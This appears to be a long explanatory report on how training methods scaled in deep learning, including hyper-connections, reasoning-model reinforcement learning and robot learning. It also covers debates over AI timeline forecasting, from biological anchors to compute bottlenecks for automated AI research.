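Lowering the learning rate for every layer works poorly, because a training step changes a Transformer's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens) by the same amount at any width. A rate low enough for the output layer therefore leaves the embeddings almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues instead scale each layer's starting weights and learning rate with the width. In the example, V starts at a size of about 1/n and its learning rate shrinks by a factor of n, while the rate for U grows by a factor of n. The term above is then about θ × x at every width. They also divide attention scores by the query's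 length d instead of √d, because training makes queries and keys resemble each other, so their product grows in proportion to d.

The best settings now barely depend on width, so a team can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. The large model beat the published 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests and roughly matched one twice its size.

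The comparison isn't clean because, when they retrained the original as a check, they mistakenly gave it a different way of encoding word positions. Their own large run also diverged so often in 16-bit arithmetic that they switched to 32-bit. Scaling with width removed one cause of instability, but others remained.

### Reproducing a large model's failure in a small one

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a way to study the remaining causes with less compute. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, they raised the learning rate in small models until the failures of large ones appeared. One of these failures had been seen in a vision model with 22 billion parameters, whose attention scores grew during training until a single token received almost all the attention. Normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them had fixed the large model,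 and it also fixed the small ones. Without it, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as models grew, so a rate that works in every small test can still fail in the full-size run.

Every run whose largest attention score passed about 10,000 had diverged. They then fitted a curve to this score across model sizes and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass this threshold and diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, with a score close to the predicted one. So researchers can fit a curve for trainability that is separate from the curve for loss.

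The same method exposed a less obvious problem in the AdamW optimiser. AdamW divides each weight's average slope by the typical size of its recent slopes plus a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. Slopes shrink as models and learning rates grow. Once the typical slope is about 10⁻⁸, the constant halves the step, and it shrinks the step further when slopes are smaller. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate.

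In these tests, scaling with width kept the best learning rate steady, but it didn't improve the loss or widen the range of rates that worked. That weakens the case that it improves models as well as reducing the compute needed for tuning. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes in the loss.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into spikes while training its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the spikes always came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routing step, which picks the parts of the network each token will use, seemed to make them worse. Returning to an earlier saved state helped only until the next spike. DeepSeek's engineers fixed the problem by using slightly older weights to choose the routes and by clamping certain values between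 −10 and 10. In this case scaling came before the failure and the fixes, and the engineers say that why the fixes work is still an open question.

### Hyper-connections

Where a residual connection carries one signal past a layer, *Hyper-Connections* (2024) proposed carrying several copies side by side, called streams:

X_next = B·X + C·F(A·X)

X holds the streams, usually four, and F is the layer. The learned weights A combine the streams into the layer's input, C sets how much of the layer's output each stream receives, and B mixes the streams. With one stream and A, B and C all set to 1, this is an ordinary residual connection. The layer keeps its usual width, so the number of operations hardly rises. The design improved models with 1 billion parameters.

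Over many layers, however, the signal passes through the product of all the B matrices, and such products had made early deep networks fail. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way, and its loss surged at around step 12,000. The product of the matrices amplified the signal up to 3,000 times. An increase of 14 per cent per layer would produce that amplification in 61 layers.

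Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces every entry of B to be zero or more and every row and column to add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. If two streams hold 10 and 2, and each keeps 90 per cent of itself and takes 10 per cent of the other, they become 9.2 and 2.8, and the total is still 12. Multiplying such matrices together gives another matrix of the same kind, so this holds at any depth. To build B, the computer makes its entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, and the largest enlargement across the network was about 1.6.

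The constrained model's final loss was 0.021 lower than an ordinary residual network's, and it took 6.7 per cent longer to train. On a set of hard reasoning tasks it scored 51.0, against 43.8 for the ordinary network and 48.9 for unconstrained hyper-connections. Its advantage in loss shrank only slightly between 3 billion and 27 billion parameters. A small experiment had been enough to show the benefit of extra streams, but the flaw appeared only in a large one. The stable version came about fifteen months after the original design. By mid-2026 DeepSeek had used it in V4, which is about sixty times the size of the test model, and in September *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a form that halves its memory traffic.

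In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the constraint was the right fix by switching the parts on and off in a model with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token. The last column averages the scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and Chinese.

| Weights A and C | Mixing B | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
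| Ordinary residual connection | none | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | none | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Learned | constrained (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Fixed | constrained | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |

Mixing the streams helps when it is unconstrained, but the constraint that makes it safe removes nearly all of the gain, and leaving the streams unmixed does about as well. Zhang and colleagues' simplified design, which also computes its weights less often, adds 2.4 per cent to training time, compared with about 7 per cent for mHC at the same width. They also trained a 230-billion-parameter model at ten times the normal learning rate. The gradients of the mHC version spiked to about 1.9 million, while those of the unmixed version stayed bounded. This was a deliberate stress test, and DeepSeek did train V4 with mHC. The story still resembles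 that of layer-wise pre-training, in which an elaborate fix worked and a simpler one then did the same job.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) made them prominent. The recipe is reinforcement learning, which means training by reward, on problems with checkable answers:

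1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests.
2. Have it write several solutions, often 16, each up to thousands of tokens long.
3. Score each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Subtract the average score for that problem, then adjust the weights so that solutions with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.

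If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right solution counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 fail, every solution counts 0 and the model learns nothing. The recipe therefore needs a model that already solves some of the problems some of the time. Pre-training at scale produced such a model, so this recipe depended on earlier scaling, much as residual connections depended on networks that were already deep.

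Scaling followed within months, which is unusually fast, partly because the chips were already there. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute. A tenfold increase from that level would still use less than half as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released in April 2025. By November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that, judging by what people were posting online, companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. That is hearsay, but reinforcement learning compute was clearly growing.

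### How predictably does reinforcement learning scale?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the share of unseen problems solved, R, with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, C is the compute, A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. With invented values of R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the model solves 40 per cent of problems after 2,000 hours, 47 per cent after 4,000 and 56 per cent after 18,000.

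At high compute, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), the same form as a scaling law for loss but with a very different exponent. The best recipe in a 16,000-hour comparison had a B of about 2, so doubling the compute cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter. In pre-training, halving the gap can take a thousandfold increase in compute. A given model on a given set of problems therefore gets most of what it can from reinforcement learning fairly soon, and further progress needs a higher ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model had one, and it passed the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

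Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the measured results followed it closely. But this forecast only doubled the compute, whereas companies extrapolated the 2020 scaling laws for language models much further.

Predictability also depended on the recipe. Some recipes became unstable at around 4,000 GPU-hours. Small batches of problems gave better results than larger ones at first but worse results later, and longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 under the initial recipe, but made little difference once the other improvements were in place. The fixes for deep networks had overlapped in the same way.

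Whether there is a ceiling remains unsettled. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to results from a 14-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks, one that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the measured range well, and they differ only outside it.

These curves could also overstate general ability. Khatri and colleagues tested on problems like those used in training, and some runs with small batches kept improving on those problems after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks. Sutskever suggested to Patel that this might be expected more widely, because companies can pre-train on all the text they have, but for reinforcement learning someone has to choose the problems, and teams may take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on.

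### Robot learning

Robotics has no recipe that most researchers accept. Some teams train networks to imitate recorded human demonstrations, some use reinforcement learning in simulators, and others start from models trained on video. The field also has no equivalent of web text, so teams must collect much of their data themselves.

Robotics researchers have claimed scaling laws anyway. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues gathered more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance with unfamiliar objects in new places rose roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same setting soon stopped helping. The tasks were narrow, such as pouring water, so the result is closer to Banko and Brill's word-choice curves than to a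 scaling law for a general model.

Generalist AI made a broader claim in November 2025 about GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. It reported that the error in predicting a robot's next action fell as a power law in the amount of data, and that models with about 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from new data while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. The claim rests on the company's private data and largely on prediction error, and lower error need not mean that a robot completes more tasks. Language models had the same gap between loss and usefulness until GPT-3. In robotics, scaling curves have appeared before researchers have agreed on a recipe, and it is too early to say how long large-scale investment will take to pay off.

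### Recipes that failed when enlarged

Published cases make this pattern look more reliable than it is. If a company tries ten promising recipes and describes only the one that works at scale, readers will conclude that a working recipe reliably scales.

Attention takes so much computation on long texts that the Chinese company MiniMax tried a hybrid model, which replaced part of it with an approximation that needs less. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that small hybrid models matched full attention on the standard benchmarks. At larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts, and MiniMax went back to full attention for M2. MiniMax also tested a version in which most tokens attend only to nearby text. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, this version scored 72 on a task of finding common words in a text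 of 128,000 tokens, against 90 for full attention.

Size alone may not have exposed the weakness. The engineers say the benchmarks they used for the small models are now saturated, so a harder test might have caught it earlier. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) supports both explanations. Models whose attention computation grows only in proportion to text length were worse at retrieving facts, and two common test suites did not reveal this even at 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the deficit was harder to establish, and several other differences between designs almost disappeared.

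Small tests can mislead in the other direction too. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting a language model from smaller random weights cut the loss by about 0.05 at 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. A laboratory that saw only those two numbers would reasonably have dropped the idea. The researchers found that the benefit shrank because a small constant in the normalisation step swamped the weaker signals and attention concentrated too heavily on the first token. Fixing both problems restored the gain.

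The same caution applies to MiniMax's failure. Raschka notes that some objections to more efficient attention concern current software, not the idea itself. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax has since returned to a form of sparse attention for its next model, M3. DeepSeek's V4 uses compressed and sparse attention at 1.6 trillion parameters. A recipe that fails when enlarged may be wrong or may lack one more fix, and outsiders can't tell which if a company quietly abandons it.

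## What does the history imply for forecasting which bottleneck comes first?

If deep learning succeeded because computers became fast enough, forecasters can use chip prices to estimate when the next breakthrough will come. If it succeeded because researchers found methods that worked, chip prices are a poor guide, because nobody can predict when researchers will find the next one. Forecasters of advanced AI have built detailed arguments on both views.

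### Compute first: biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave dates for transformative AI, which means roughly AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Her method combines four estimates:

1. **The compute needed with 2020 methods.** Nobody knows this, so Cotra used several reference points from biology, the "anchors". One is the computation a human brain does while growing up. Another is the computation of all animal brains over the whole of evolution. Others assume a neural network about as large as a brain and vary the length of the tasks it has to learn, since longer tasks take more compute per lesson. She put 90 per cent of her probability on the anchors and left 10 per cent for the possibility that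 all of them are too low.
2. **Better methods.** These lower the requirement every year.
3. **Chip prices.** These determine how much compute a dollar buys.
4. **Spending.** This is how much a developer will pay for one training run.

The last three estimates give the growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for how well methods use it. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the chance that a developer can afford the required compute by then. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the report gave a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

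Epoch AI describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck. The framework assumes that once developers can afford the compute, the methods will also be available. Deep learning gives this assumption some support. Rectified units and dropout followed within a few years of programmable graphics cards, and researchers had little reason to work on very deep networks before they could afford to train them. The framework is also practical, because forecasters can extend the long record of chip prices but have no similar record for ideas.

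Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used the same approach in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. In his model, capability rises continuously with training compute and with work on algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up AI research, so effective compute grows faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

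Compute and methods multiply in both models, so more of one can always make up for less of the other. Neither model has an obvious way to represent a network that fails to train at all. Besides steady improvement, Cotra did allow for breakthroughs that make an impossible training task feasible, which is close to what this history calls trainability. But she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

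### Ideas first: Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought the whole approach was wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the compute a task needs depends on the method, so nobody can know how much human-level AI needs before knowing how to build it. Biology shows how much compute evolution's method needs, but the engineers' method may need a completely different amount. The essay is an imagined dialogue that opens in 1988, when Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for about 2010.

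The ImageNet contest shows how badly a trend can mislead when the method changes. The winning top-5 error was 28.2 per cent in 2010, and the best older method got 26.2 per cent in 2012, an improvement of about a percentage point a year. Extending that line would have predicted an error of 15.3 per cent in about 2023. AlexNet reached it in the 2012 contest with some help from extra images. An average of five networks trained only on the contest's images got 16.4 per cent.

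Yudkowsky thought it was a good bet that AI would eventually arrive, because people kept working on it and making slow progress, and because brains prove that the problem has a solution. He thought the date was harder to predict. Some people had foreseen nuclear weapons, for example, but not that they would arrive in 1945.

Yudkowsky also expected Cotra's dates to be too late. If today's methods would need until the 2050s, many people would look for better ones in the meantime, and someone would probably find one. AI could therefore arrive earlier either because deep learning succeeds sooner than she forecast or because something else replaces it. In the dialogue, he also rejected treating her dates as a soft upper limit, because people who don't know how to build AI could need more than ten times as much computation as biology did.

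Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the criticism was mostly about assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make, both about how developers would build transformative AI and about how the report's compute estimates relate to an overall view of when such AI will arrive. In an earlier post on his blog Cold Takes, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he had argued that the method was useful even though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

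The disagreement depends on what the compute estimate is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict how much compute the method people actually use will need, it is close to a guess, as Yudkowsky argued. Estimating an amount that would probably be enough even with crude methods takes much weaker assumptions and gives a rough latest date. But the crude method must still be trainable. In 2005, no amount of compute that anyone could buy would have helped a researcher train deep sigmoid networks from the usual starting weights.

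### A new kind of algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) took the ideas-first view further than Yudkowsky's essay. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects language models will never become superintelligent but a different kind of learning algorithm will. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The genome that describes it is small, yet the same brain design took people from the savannah to computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

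Byrnes made the unusual claim that the new algorithm could learn to human level, starting from random weights, with a thousandth of the compute used for the leading language models of 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 needed. Byrnes expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those would take a little over three weeks, which is close to his estimate of a couple of weeks.

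Byrnes also claims that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the point where the new approach looks irrelevant from superintelligence. The *AI 2027* scenario put the same gap at millions of person-years for language models. Byrnes argues that a slow transition needs some ingredient that is slow to supply, and he couldn't think of one that would let early versions do impressive things but still hold them back from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

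This algorithm could be very valuable even though nobody has found it yet. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive many years after they become possible, but he lists some that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Deep learning's variance rule for starting weights is a better example, because it takes only a page of algebra but came 24 years after backpropagation became popular.

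Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply. He expects weaker versions of any new approach to come before the complete one. People would run them on large clusters and probably combine them with language models. He therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would have trained a very useful system on far more hardware. An approach with a simple core can also take a long time to find. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which took many years to develop.

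He also disputed an analogy with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Byrnes had said that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and going far beyond it took very little more. Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold increase in compute improved the program by two to four standard deviations of human Go skill, so going from a skilled player to well beyond the world's best, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, takes 30 to 300 times the compute. He expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI systems match top humans more generally. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times the compute.

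Other replies concerned how many separate ideas the brain contains. One commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, build something modest and then need years for the rest. Another commenter replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

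The record of trainability fits the steam-engine reply in one respect. LSTM did nothing useful until gates were added to its constant memory cell, and 30-layer networks stalled under one weight initialization rule but learned under another. But these jumps were local. The 30-layer network that trained was worse than a 14-layer one, and the extra depth did not improve results until residual connections were introduced.

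In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes thinks it is closer to the truth that machine learning researchers quickly approach the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The alternative is that a long series of improvements takes thousands of person-years and adds up to orders of magnitude. He bases his view on the history of language models, because he believes learning algorithms have gained little since the Transformer. He calls this evidence weak and says the history of image networks might look different. It does, since seven years of work cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 44-fold.

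### A model in which progress waits for the last input

Behind most of these arguments is a simple picture, in which a breakthrough needs several inputs and happens when the last one arrives. If t₁ to t_n are the dates at which the inputs become available, the earliest date for the breakthrough is

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, t_n)

The bottleneck is the input that arrives last. Speeding up any other input would not bring the breakthrough sooner. Speeding up the last one helps only until the next-latest input becomes the constraint, so the gap between the two latest arrival dates measures how long the bottleneck delayed the breakthrough.

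Under this model, a date forecast from compute alone is the earliest a breakthrough could come, rather than the rough latest date it would be if crude methods sufficed. Suppose a breakthrough needs a new idea, enough compute and enough data, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of being available by 2035. The chance of having all three by then is one in eight. For the breakthrough to have an even chance, each input would need a 79 per cent chance.

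Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition needed at least backpropagation, programmable graphics chips, a large set of labelled images and good starting weights. Each can reasonably be dated to a range of years.

| Input | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986, popularised in *Nature* | 1986 |
| Programmable graphics chips | 2007, CUDA | 2010, record on handwritten digits |
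| Labelled images | 2009, ImageNet published | 2010, first ImageNet contest |
| Good starting weights | 1998, *Efficient Backprop* | 2010, Glorot and Bengio's rule |

Backpropagation was ready at least twelve years before any other input and more than twenty before the last one, so it was not the final bottleneck. With the early dates, labelled images came last, in 2009, but having them sooner would have saved at most two years, because graphics chips weren't ready until 2007. With the late dates, three inputs tie in 2010, and having any one of them sooner would have saved no time. Someone who takes the early date for the weights and the late date for the chips could blame hardware, and someone who does the opposite could blame ideas.

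Rectified units and dropout arrived in the two years between 2010 and AlexNet, and adding them to the table makes ideas the bottleneck again. AlexNet also didn't use Glorot and Bengio's rule, so one of the table's four inputs wasn't strictly necessary for the result it is supposed to explain.

The dates are probably close together for a reason. Cheap computers and cameras filled the web with photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team could collect, and the market for games paid for the graphics chips. Layer-wise pre-training had meanwhile brought people back to deep networks, and some of them then worked out why ordinary training failed. The model treats the dates as independent, but when one input becomes available, or is about to, the others become more valuable and people work harder on them.

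### How much one case can support

A forecaster who draws a rule from this episode is relying on one breakthrough with at least six candidate causes. The bottleneck has also varied in later cases. For GPT-3, the Transformer and the web text already existed, but someone still had to decide to pay for the compute. For reasoning models, the chips and the pre-trained models were available before the training recipe. Robotics has plenty of chips and several competing training recipes but no equivalent of web text.

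The list of bottlenecks also comes from hindsight. Few people in 2005 would have named dropout, rectified units or video-game hardware as what image recognition was missing. Even Hinton's list of what had been missing changed from one talk to another. A forecaster needs the list in advance and can't include an item that nobody has thought of. This is the strongest point in Yudkowsky's favour, and it applies to forecasts of data and compute as much as to forecasts of ideas.

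People also mostly write histories of fields that succeeded. Neuroscience has, by Byrnes's count, about 100,000 papers on how the brain works, along with decades of effort and billions of dollars, and it still has no accepted theory of the cortex. If historians compared deep learning with a dozen such fields, they might find that progress usually doesn't follow when the inputs arrive. The comparison would also make it easier to tell which inputs are necessary.

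The assumption that most weakens the last-arriving-input model is that inputs can't replace one another. Dropout let Krizhevsky and colleagues use extra compute to make up for too few images. By the estimate least favourable to graphics cards, their two cards were about 16 times as fast as a four-core processor. If graphics chips had never become programmable, and ordinary processors had kept doubling in speed every 20 months, the processors would have caught up in four doublings, or just under seven years. AlexNet would then have come in about 2019, or earlier if a group had been willing to wait three months for each run. The graphics cards therefore brought the breakthrough forward by a few years, whereas the model implies that it would never have happened without them.

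Scaling up can't substitute for a better method when a recipe doesn't train. More images would have done very little for the deep sigmoid network, and doubling the depth of a plain 2015 network made its results worse. Both kinds of forecaster are therefore right in a limited range. Once a recipe trains, compute and better methods are largely interchangeable and Cotra's multiplication is a sensible approximation, though some gains grow with scale. Before that, the forecast depends on when someone finds a particular missing idea. A trend in compute can't show when that will happen, though cheap compute makes the search easier.

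### How the forecasts have fared

Transformative AI doesn't exist yet, so the best available test of these forecasts is to check their inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) uses a 2025 review by John Crox, which compares Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in how fast methods improve. Cotra assumed about 30 per cent a year, but the measured rate was about 200 per cent.

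Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and a survey of six other fields of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra thought progress would be slower on a transformative task than on narrow benchmarks that many people optimise directly, so she deliberately chose a cautious rate, a halving about every 32 months. Later evidence suggests the opposite, because measured progress has been much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

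The table shows how much each correction matters if the requirement is a trillion times 2020 levels and growth stays constant. The forecast growth in compute is the total growth divided by the growth in methods.

| Assumptions | Methods, growth a year | Compute, growth a year | Together | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.3× | 2.8× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Compute corrected | 1.3× | 3.6× | 4.7× | 18 |
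| Methods corrected | 3.0× | 2.8× | 8.4× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.0× | 3.6× | 10.7× | 12 |

Crox's full rerun of Davidson's model moves its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. The forecast was built on compute, but its main error was in its estimate of algorithmic progress. The measured threefold gain a year from better algorithms probably depends partly on compute, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain in language models since the LSTM comes from changes whose advantage grows with compute, and Forethought regards this as weak evidence against projecting past rates of algorithmic progress forwards. If spending on compute slowed, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too, and both would make the 2030 date too early.

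The blogger Nostalgebraist wrote that Cotra's large model really depended on one or two numbers, and complained that she had based her figure for algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research argued that she should have treated such numbers as uncertain and changing over time. By early 2026, many forecasters favoured dates so early that her model had given those dates less than a 10 per cent chance.

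Cotra has revised her forecasts several times. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She cited surprisingly fast progress, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI systems would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, and in Planned Obsolescence (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

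The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts in the same direction. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague's forecast moved by a similar amount. Some compute-based forecasts have been too early, though. Moravec's date of 2010 passed without human-level AI, and by 1998 he had moved his estimate for affordable hardware of that power to the 2020s.

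Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but the new approach he thought might be the reason hasn't appeared. Instead, deep learning improved faster than she expected. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, counts only two clear breaks in the trends, the faster growth of training runs from around 2010 and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. He thinks neither is the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. A forecaster who waited for a new idea before expecting rapid progress would have failed to predict most of the progress of the last six years.

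Byrnes has partly revised his view of language models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), he said he should never have predicted that they would plateau, and that they have become more capable than he would have guessed. He still thinks they struggle with problems far from their training data. Yet Planned Obsolescence describes how, by early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, imperfectly, when either would take a person weeks or months. Those tasks were closely specified, but the agents' success makes it harder to believe, as Byrnes did, that language models will remain research aids comparable to a search engine. They may find the new algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes forecast that finding it would take 5 to 25 years, which means between 2030 and 2050, so the forecast can't be shown to be wrong for some time.

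## Will ideas or computing power limit AI research next?

In the past, people supplied the ideas and used computers to test them. AI systems now do part of both jobs. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. If this continues, ideas and code could become plentiful while chips for experiments stay scarce.

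People disagree about how much that scarcity would matter. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, describes some observers who expect fully automated AI research and rapid acceleration, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Much of the dispute depends on how much more research a laboratory gets from extra researchers, human or artificial, when its compute stays the same.

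### Two inputs that partly replace each other

Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the resulting research effort, K is the compute for experiments, L is researchers' labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher by σ per cent. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as Cobb-Douglas.

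Suppose that γ is ½ and that compute stays at 1 while labour grows.

| Labour | Easy substitution (σ = 2) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Poor substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 2.00 |

If researchers can easily substitute for compute, a thousand times as many of them produce 266 times the research effort, because careful design and better choice of experiments make up for the lack of extra chips. If they are poor substitutes, research effort never quite doubles, since most of them are waiting for results. Once there are a thousand times as many researchers, doubling compute adds less than 3 per cent to research effort if substitution is easy, but almost doubles it if substitution is poor.

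Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be far above the starting level. At σ = 0.9 it is 512 times the starting effort, and a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort only about 17-fold. So proof that compute must eventually hold research back is little evidence about whether it will do so in the next few years.

The stakes are higher if the researchers are themselves AI, because better algorithms then let the same chips run more of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this feedback would make progress speed up without limit on a fixed stock of chips. Call the quality of algorithms A, and let it grow at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. Here φ describes how past progress affects the next step, and λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The speed-up requires:

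- **σ above 1:** φ + λ > 1
- **σ equal to 1:** φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1
- **σ below 1:** φ > 1

In another invented example, φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = ½. The sum is 1.2 with easy substitution, so progress explodes. With Cobb-Douglas it is 0.8, and growth slows. With poor substitution only φ counts, and 0.4 is far too small for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

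### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If the laboratories responded by greatly increasing their compute per employee, compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other.

Their baseline estimate was 2.58. At that value, a tenfold rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead a laboratory to use about 380 times as much compute per employee. Extra AI researchers could then make up for scarce chips, and an explosion on fixed compute would at least be possible.

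They also tried counting experiments instead of operations. Testing a method for the largest models may require a run nearly as large as those models' training runs, which have grown over time. They therefore divided each laboratory's research compute by the compute of its training runs, which gives roughly the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

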